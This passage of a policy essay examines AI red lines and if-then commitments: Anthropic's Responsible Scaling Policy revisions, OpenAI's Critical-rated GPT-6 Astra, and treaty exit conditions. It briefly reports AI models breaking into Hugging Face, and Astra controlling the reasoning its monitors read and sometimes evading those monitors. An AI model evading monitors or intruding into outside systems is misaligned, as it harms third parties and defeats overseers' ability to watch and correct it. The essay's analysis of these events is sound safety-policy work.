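
Almost any line on capability will be arbitrary, because capability grows continuously. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone doubles every five months, a model that manages 20-hour tasks will be followed about six weeks later by one that manages 24-hour tasks. A government would struggle to explain why it would tolerate the first model but sabotage a data centre over the second. The online discussion *Smokey, this is not Nam* adds that models are much better at some things than others, and that a model can ace a benchmark and still be far from posing a grave danger. A test score can therefore cross a line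 long before the model is as dangerous as the score is meant to indicate.

Red lines based on test results are imprecise because the results depend on how each government runs the test. Suppose two governments agree that no model may succeed in more than half of its attempts to break into a simulated network. One gives the model two hours and records 45 percent, while the other gives it eight hours and better tools and records 60 percent. Both have followed the agreement honestly, but they disagree about whether anyone has broken it. If they distrust each other, each is likely to see the other's choice of test as a trick.

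A limit on training compute would be more precise but incomplete. A developer could stay below it and let the finished model run for longer on each task, which often improves the results. It could also combine several models that are each within the limit. Similarly, a state could respect a ban on uranium enrichment and still make a nuclear bomb from plutonium.

Inspectors would also have trouble finding a hidden training run. Ten thousand powerful chips could reach 10^26 operations in about four months, in a building that looks like any other data centre. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and a government can count them. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a customer service chatbot, and their owner can copy the finished model without using up any material.

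"Human control" has most of these problems. Neither China's governance framework nor the November understanding between Trump and Xi sets a minimum for how much a human must do. An officer who approved 300 targets proposed by an AI system during an eight-hour shift would have an average of 96 seconds for each, and might have no information except what the system provides. Both governments could still say they had kept their word, because a human took part in every decision. They could fix this only by agreeing on a measurable requirement, such as a minimum review time or a separate source of information.

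The understanding also reverses the combination that Altman found in 1962, since its demand is vague. Neither government has announced a consequence, even a vague one. Altman's window might still open after a violation, but only once the other side found out. By then the violator could have had months to copy the model, protect its data centres and stop worrying about retaliation.

### Nuclear launch authority and self-improving AI

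Two proposed bans show how much the choice of line matters. One would forbid states to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi came close to this ban in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other would forbid AI that improves itself. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Chinese and Western scientists, included a version of this ban, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

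| | No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | No self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary? | No, since either a human gives the order or a machine does | Yes, unless it covers only full automation |
| Imprecise? | Slightly | Very |
| Incomplete? | Yes, AI could still shape what the human sees | Yes, people could approve changes they do not understand |
| Unverifiable? | Almost entirely | Largely, though inspectors could watch chips |
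| Gain from breaking it | Usually small | Possibly enormous |

The launch ban is harder to verify, because no nuclear power will show a rival how its command system works. But it is much more likely to last, because leaders have little wish to hand over the most important decision they could make, and so have little reason to break the ban.

As with deterring attackers, the expected penalty for crossing a red line must exceed the gain. Suppose the penalty is 40. If automatic launch would be worth 1 to a state, a 3 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If self-improving AI would be worth 30, the chance has to be above 75 percent.

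A government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders may see a significant benefit in an automatic launch system that can retaliate without them. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on the order to launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. Soviet designers reportedly kept a few officers in the chain, so even a very frightened government hesitated to remove people entirely. An insecure state with a small arsenal would be the most likely to break a ban on automatic launch.

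The ban would also prevent less than it appears to. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning. If an AI system had identified the attack, estimated the casualties and recommended a response, the president would formally decide but could have little basis for disagreeing. A ban that also covered warning systems would be more complete, but militaries want AI in those systems, so it would be harder for states to agree on and keep.

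A ban on self-improving AI would be harder to maintain because companies already use AI to build AI. If AI does 60 percent of the research on the next model, there is no natural point between 60 and 100 percent at which improvement by people becomes self-improvement. Full automation is the nearest thing to an obvious line, but a company could technically comply by keeping one employee to approve every change.

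Rivalry adds to the temptation to cheat. A government that believes self-improving AI could give one country a decisive lead would expect to lose badly if it kept the ban and its rival did not, so it may cheat only because it expects its rival to. Launch authority doesn't create the same pressure. A state has good reason to be alarmed when its rival lets a machine control its missiles, but it does not fall behind.

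A domestic ban would be easier, because a government can put evaluators inside its own companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes. Between states, a tripwire might serve as a substitute. Altman, writing about land grabs, thinks that a clear declaration is often not enough to deter a fait accompli and that a tripwire is frequently the best way to do so. The small Western garrison in West Berlin was a tripwire during the Cold War. An attacker could not take the city without fighting those soldiers, so a violation would have been impossible to miss.

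For AI, the red line could be the expulsion of foreign inspectors from the largest data centres. Governments could treat expulsion as a violation without first agreeing on how much automation is too much. Expulsion is a single visible act, so it is neither arbitrary nor hard to verify. But inspectors cannot watch undeclared sites, and few governments would welcome foreigners into buildings also used for military work.

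Crossing a tripwire also does not force anyone to respond. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002. This was public knowledge within days, yet North Korea went on to test its first nuclear bomb less than four years later.

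## What happens to an if-then commitment when its condition is met?

AI developers that have reached their own danger thresholds have mostly added safeguards, but they have kept promises to stop less consistently. Similarly, government rules that require tests and reports have lasted better than rules that would have blocked a model.

An if-then commitment settles the response before its condition is met, whereas other governments had to work out how to respond to North Korea after it expelled nuclear inspectors. Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on these commitments and later joined Anthropic, saw them as a compromise that people can accept even if they disagree about when the danger will come.

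In Karnofsky's weapons example, the tripwire could be a model that gives a malicious person a better than 10 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person would have a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. Nobody can safely test this directly, so testers would give the model easier tasks, and the developer would add safeguards once the model came close to the tripwire.

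### Why the promise gets harder to keep

When the condition is met, the cost of keeping the promise, which was distant when the developer made it, becomes immediate. Suppose a pause would cost a company 100 when it happens and save it 150 later by lowering the chance of a disaster. Its executives give anything in the future half the weight of something today, a habit economists call present bias. When they make the promise, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so they count them as 50 and 75 and promise sincerely. When the dangerous model arrives, they count the cost as 100 and the benefit still as 75, so they look for a way out, even though the danger is what they expected.

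Sceptics' support for an if-then commitment is also likely to be weakest when its condition is met, because they signed without expecting to have to pause. A sceptic who sees a 5 percent chance that the model will ever arrive counts only 5 percent of the loss from a pause when deciding whether to sign. This makes the commitment easy to sign, but if the model does arrive, the sceptic faces the full loss.

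Karnofsky argues that a company with a commitment can forecast when its models will reach the tripwire and start building safeguards early. If starting early reduced the cost of the pause from 100 to 60, the executives in the example would keep their word. They would also keep it if breaking it brought an immediate penalty of more than 25.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes another remedy, which is to act on the promises people would have made years ago. It suggests that someone in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI has since done such things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. This is a useful check on whether people have got used to a danger, but it lets critics choose the triggers with hindsight. Early triggers can also be too cautious, because people set them before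 understanding the technology.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments encouraged companies to make if-then commitments, and sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. They would take advice from their home governments where appropriate, but each company chose its own measure and cutoff, judged its own models and faced no penalty for breaking its word. Karnofsky warned that same year that voluntary promises alone would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and hoped that regulators would make the successful promises legally binding.

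### Anthropic's safeguards and its promise to pause

Anthropic published one of the first policies of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

The policy's first big test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help people make chemical or biological weapons. It applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, which included classifiers (programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones). Anthropic (2026) says it took such precautions even when unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, and that it could do so at a reasonable cost. This is good evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a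 company does, at least when keeping it is affordable.

But Anthropic also changed the commitment shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May, eight days before announcing the new protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic had found a mistake in the standard or could not meet it in time.

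In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. The company explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

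Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but found them more interested in competitiveness and growth. It doubted that it could meet the highest safety levels alone, and cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

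Ambiguous test results are a reason to act earlier or test better, and don't show that a pause would be wrong. The possibility that adequate safeguards might be impossible is not a good objection either, because the pause was meant for that situation. The argument about competitors is the strongest, and it depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would have influenced anyone else, for example by giving legislators evidence that the danger was real. Nobody found out whether it would have, because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to pause.

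In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it made the change openly before reaching the higher levels, so it probably kept to the letter of the policy. Still, other companies and governments cannot rely much on a promise that its maker can withdraw when keeping it looks likely to become burdensome.

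The February change was one of several revisions that altered different parts of Anthropic's thresholds:

| Date | Change | Part of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help leads to more testing instead of stricter safeguards | Consequence |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next level before it reaches the current one | Measure |
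| May 2025 | The security standard leaves out sophisticated insiders | Consequence |
| February 2026 | Public goals and risk reports replace the general promise to pause | Consequence |
| July 2026 | AI research counts as dramatically faster only if overall progress speeds up | Measure |

The July change concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If progress would have fallen to half of last year's rate without AI, but AI kept it at last year's rate, then AI would have doubled the speed of progress. The company would still not count the threshold as met. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate suggests this has not begun. The company admits that it has found this threshold difficult to define.

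Some revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added thresholds for models' ability to do AI research in 2024 and to help state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### OpenAI at the Critical level

OpenAI kept a written commitment to halt development, then reached the threshold that was supposed to trigger it. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could continue to develop a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical", the level above "high". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with a rule based on capability. A model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry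 out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

The wording leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. The company writes the standard that ends the halt, and the halt clause requires only that it specify the safeguards. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether they do, after advice from an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

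The first such model was GPT-6 Astra:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused the work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
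| 3 September | Released Astra |

Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first announced that it might be Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, described the company's new controls as a way to let development continue safely, and work that already met them did not have to stop.

The longest interruptions had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown both to Astra's abilities and to the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident in particular. The break-in may therefore have stopped more work than reaching the threshold did.

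The precautions were still substantial. OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet more strictly and began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. But monitoring, one of the main safeguards, became less dependable just as the company needed it more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

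Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. If the promise required a halt as soon as OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, the company broke it by stopping only part of the model's development before the new standard was ready. If it required a halt only once OpenAI was sure, the company kept it, because the safeguards were in place by then. The text better supports the second reading, although it also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework beforehand but did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, when Astra may already have passed the threshold.

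OpenAI has since given the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating and released it too. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute took this as support for the rating, though the test had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. Within about three months, OpenAI was selling models at a level it had once treated as a reason to halt development.

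### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic later paused even though it had given up its promise to do so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as the second part of a September essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse.

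No earlier commitment seems to have required the delay. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic must delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

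Amodei's explanation fits neither situation. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to claim a clear lead. He added that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted "proactively". The policy also says that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision open.

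This kind of restraint can respond to problems that nobody foresaw when writing a policy, but it is harder to check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished training one set of models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Without a published condition for starting or ending the delay, outsiders can rely on little besides the chance that an employee would speak up.

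The delay may also have hurt the company less than it appears. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, when the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Investors may have expected the delay to help the company's reputation, or thought it too short to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

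### If a competitor goes first

Some developers make their commitments depend on what their rivals do. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that lets a company drop them if someone who had made no such commitment was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause, which says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

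The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attackers and a rival's stop 70 percent. If 1,000 attackers all choose the rival's model because it is easier to misuse, 300 succeed. OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent none of these attacks, but they inconvenience honest customers and may drive them to the rival.

The totals change if attackers do not seek out the less protected model and half of them use each one. Then 5 succeed with OpenAI's model and 150 with the rival's, a total of 155. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 75 percent of attackers, 125 would succeed with its model and the total would rise to 275. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but it would have broken its condition about overall risk. That condition therefore limits OpenAI more than the requirement to stay more protective than its rival,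 and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

Several companies with such clauses could also weaken one another's safeguards. If one developer relaxes its safeguards because a careless rival has, the next developer can then compare itself to both. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the other developer slows this but does not prevent it, since a company can keep lowering its safeguards as long as they stay slightly above the other developer's. A better clause might let a company relax only the safeguards that the rival's release had made useless, and require it to restore them if the rival improved.

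Under its current policy, by contrast, Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead or when its competitors are careful, so the promise is weakest in a close race against careless rivals, when the danger may be greatest. Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that the next generation of leading models would come from a few companies interested in if-then commitments, which would have left escape clauses unused for a while. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. Unless Chinese developers adopt similar safeguards, an American company with an escape clause may soon have a reason to use it. OpenAI, however, did not cite its clause when it released Astra.

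### Repeal, delay and amendment

Governments can make promises that companies cannot cancel, but governments change their minds too.

| Rule | Consequence | Who can undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Reports to the government | The president | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| EU compute threshold | Testing, incident reports, security | Parliament and member states; the Commission can adjust the cutoff | In force |
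| EU rules for high-risk uses of AI | Checks before sale | Parliament and member states | The Commission proposed a delay before they applied |
| California's SB 53 | Published plans, incident reports | Legislature and governor | In force |
| First version of New York's RAISE Act | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legislature and governor | Ban dropped before it took effect |

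Trump repealed the American order to keep a campaign promise, not because a model had crossed its threshold. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, which was probably well above the cutoff, so the reporting rule ended just as it was starting to matter.

The European delay applies to the AI Act's rules on uses such as software that screens job applicants, which are separate from its compute threshold. In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission suggested starting these rules only once it had confirmed that technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The proposal would have replaced fixed dates with a condition, and the Commission would have decided when it was met. The Commission had a practical reason, since companies can't easily follow a rule before they know what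 it requires. But such a condition also gives companies that dislike the rule a reason to slow down work on the standards.

New York's ban and the European rules for high-risk uses both came under pressure before they applied. So did Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring, which legislators voted in 2025 to postpone from February to June 2026. A rule may be easiest to change before it applies, when companies can already see what it will cost them and nobody yet benefits from it. Present bias can affect a legislature, just as it can tempt a company to break its promise.

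Legal force helps a rule last mainly because more people have to agree to remove it. If a president who can cancel a rule alone has a 30 percent chance of wanting to, the rule has a 30 percent chance of being cancelled. If three bodies must all agree, and each independently has the same 30 percent chance, the chance of repeal is less than 3 percent. The difference is smaller in practice because one party often controls several bodies at once. Legal force did not protect New York's ban, because the governor could insist on changes before signing.

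Naming a decision-maker seems to matter less. The 2023 order assigned the reports to the Commerce Department, which could not keep the order in force. OpenAI's framework also specifies who decides, but a strict decision would hurt the same company that makes it. Naming someone outside the company who could refuse permission would probably help more.

Automatic consequences look more promising. When a model passes the European compute threshold, the developer has to argue for an exception, and officials do not first have to prove that the model is dangerous. New York's ban would have required someone to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, a judgment Anthropic had difficulty making with its biology tests. But the European consequence is also much milder than a ban, which may explain its survival more than its being automatic does.

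Making tests and cutoffs public makes it easier to notice when someone has moved a threshold, though it does not prevent repeal, as the 2023 order shows. OpenAI's definition of Critical is public, so people can argue about whether the company kept its promise, which they could not do with the secret American benchmark of 2026.

California gives company promises some legal force. A large developer must follow its published safety plan, but it may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still withdraw a promise, as long as it does so publicly. Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises in other documents, where those promises may have less legal force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, and it notes that its Preparedness Framework includes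 practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

The cases are too few and their rules too different to isolate one cause. The clearest pattern is that governments have kept rules that made developers disclose information and have avoided or dropped rules that could stop a release. No government has yet had to enforce an automatic halt on a leading model, so nobody knows whether one would last.

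### How would an agreement to limit AI end?

If governments agreed to limit frontier AI, they would also need to decide when to lift the limit. Finke imagines an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. Meeting an exit condition would raise the cap, perhaps in several steps. Until then, models would keep improving because developers would find better data and methods.

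Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that has a condition for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. An AI agreement would probably need such a condition, since a permanent limit would give up large benefits if AI became safe.

A good exit condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks are low enough. It should also be easy to verify, respect states' sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict, and Finke ranks accuracy first and precedent last. The options compare as follows:

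| Way out | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | No dispute about whether it has been met | States may refuse to join, or may break the agreement |
| Fixed term | Anyone can check the date | Developers prepare to race when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | States know it from other treaties | Others may dispute the reason, as with North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
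| Experts judge that AI is safe enough | Closest to the purpose of the agreement | Governments may disagree with the experts |

Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. States in the agreement could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build one. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study by other researchers had longer notice periods.

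An exit condition is also a danger threshold, with a measure, a cutoff, a judge and a consequence, but crossing it loosens the rules. Companies that want to build larger models therefore have a reason to reach it whether or not AI has become safe. Suppose an expert council will raise the cap once a developer shows it a reliable way to control AI, and its test wrongly approves 5 percent of unreliable methods. If ten companies each submit an unreliable method, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. Finke expects pressure from the other side too, because people who oppose AI for other reasons could try to keep the limit after the danger has gone.

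The condition is also hard to write in the way Anthropic's was. "No training run above a certain size for ten years" is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI is safe. "Experts agree that AI will remain under human control" is much closer to what matters, but the experts may face the same inconclusive tests that Anthropic did, and by then each month of delay will have an obvious downside.

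Finke recommends that the limit last for a fixed term, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During the term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Like an if-then commitment, this would let governments sign without first agreeing on what would make AI safe. It would also postpone the hardest argument until the limit is about to expire, so the treaty would have to specify what happens if the organisation cannot agree in time. Governments that wanted to race would have a reason to block agreement if the limit then lapsed, as would governments that wanted to keep the limit if it stayed in force.
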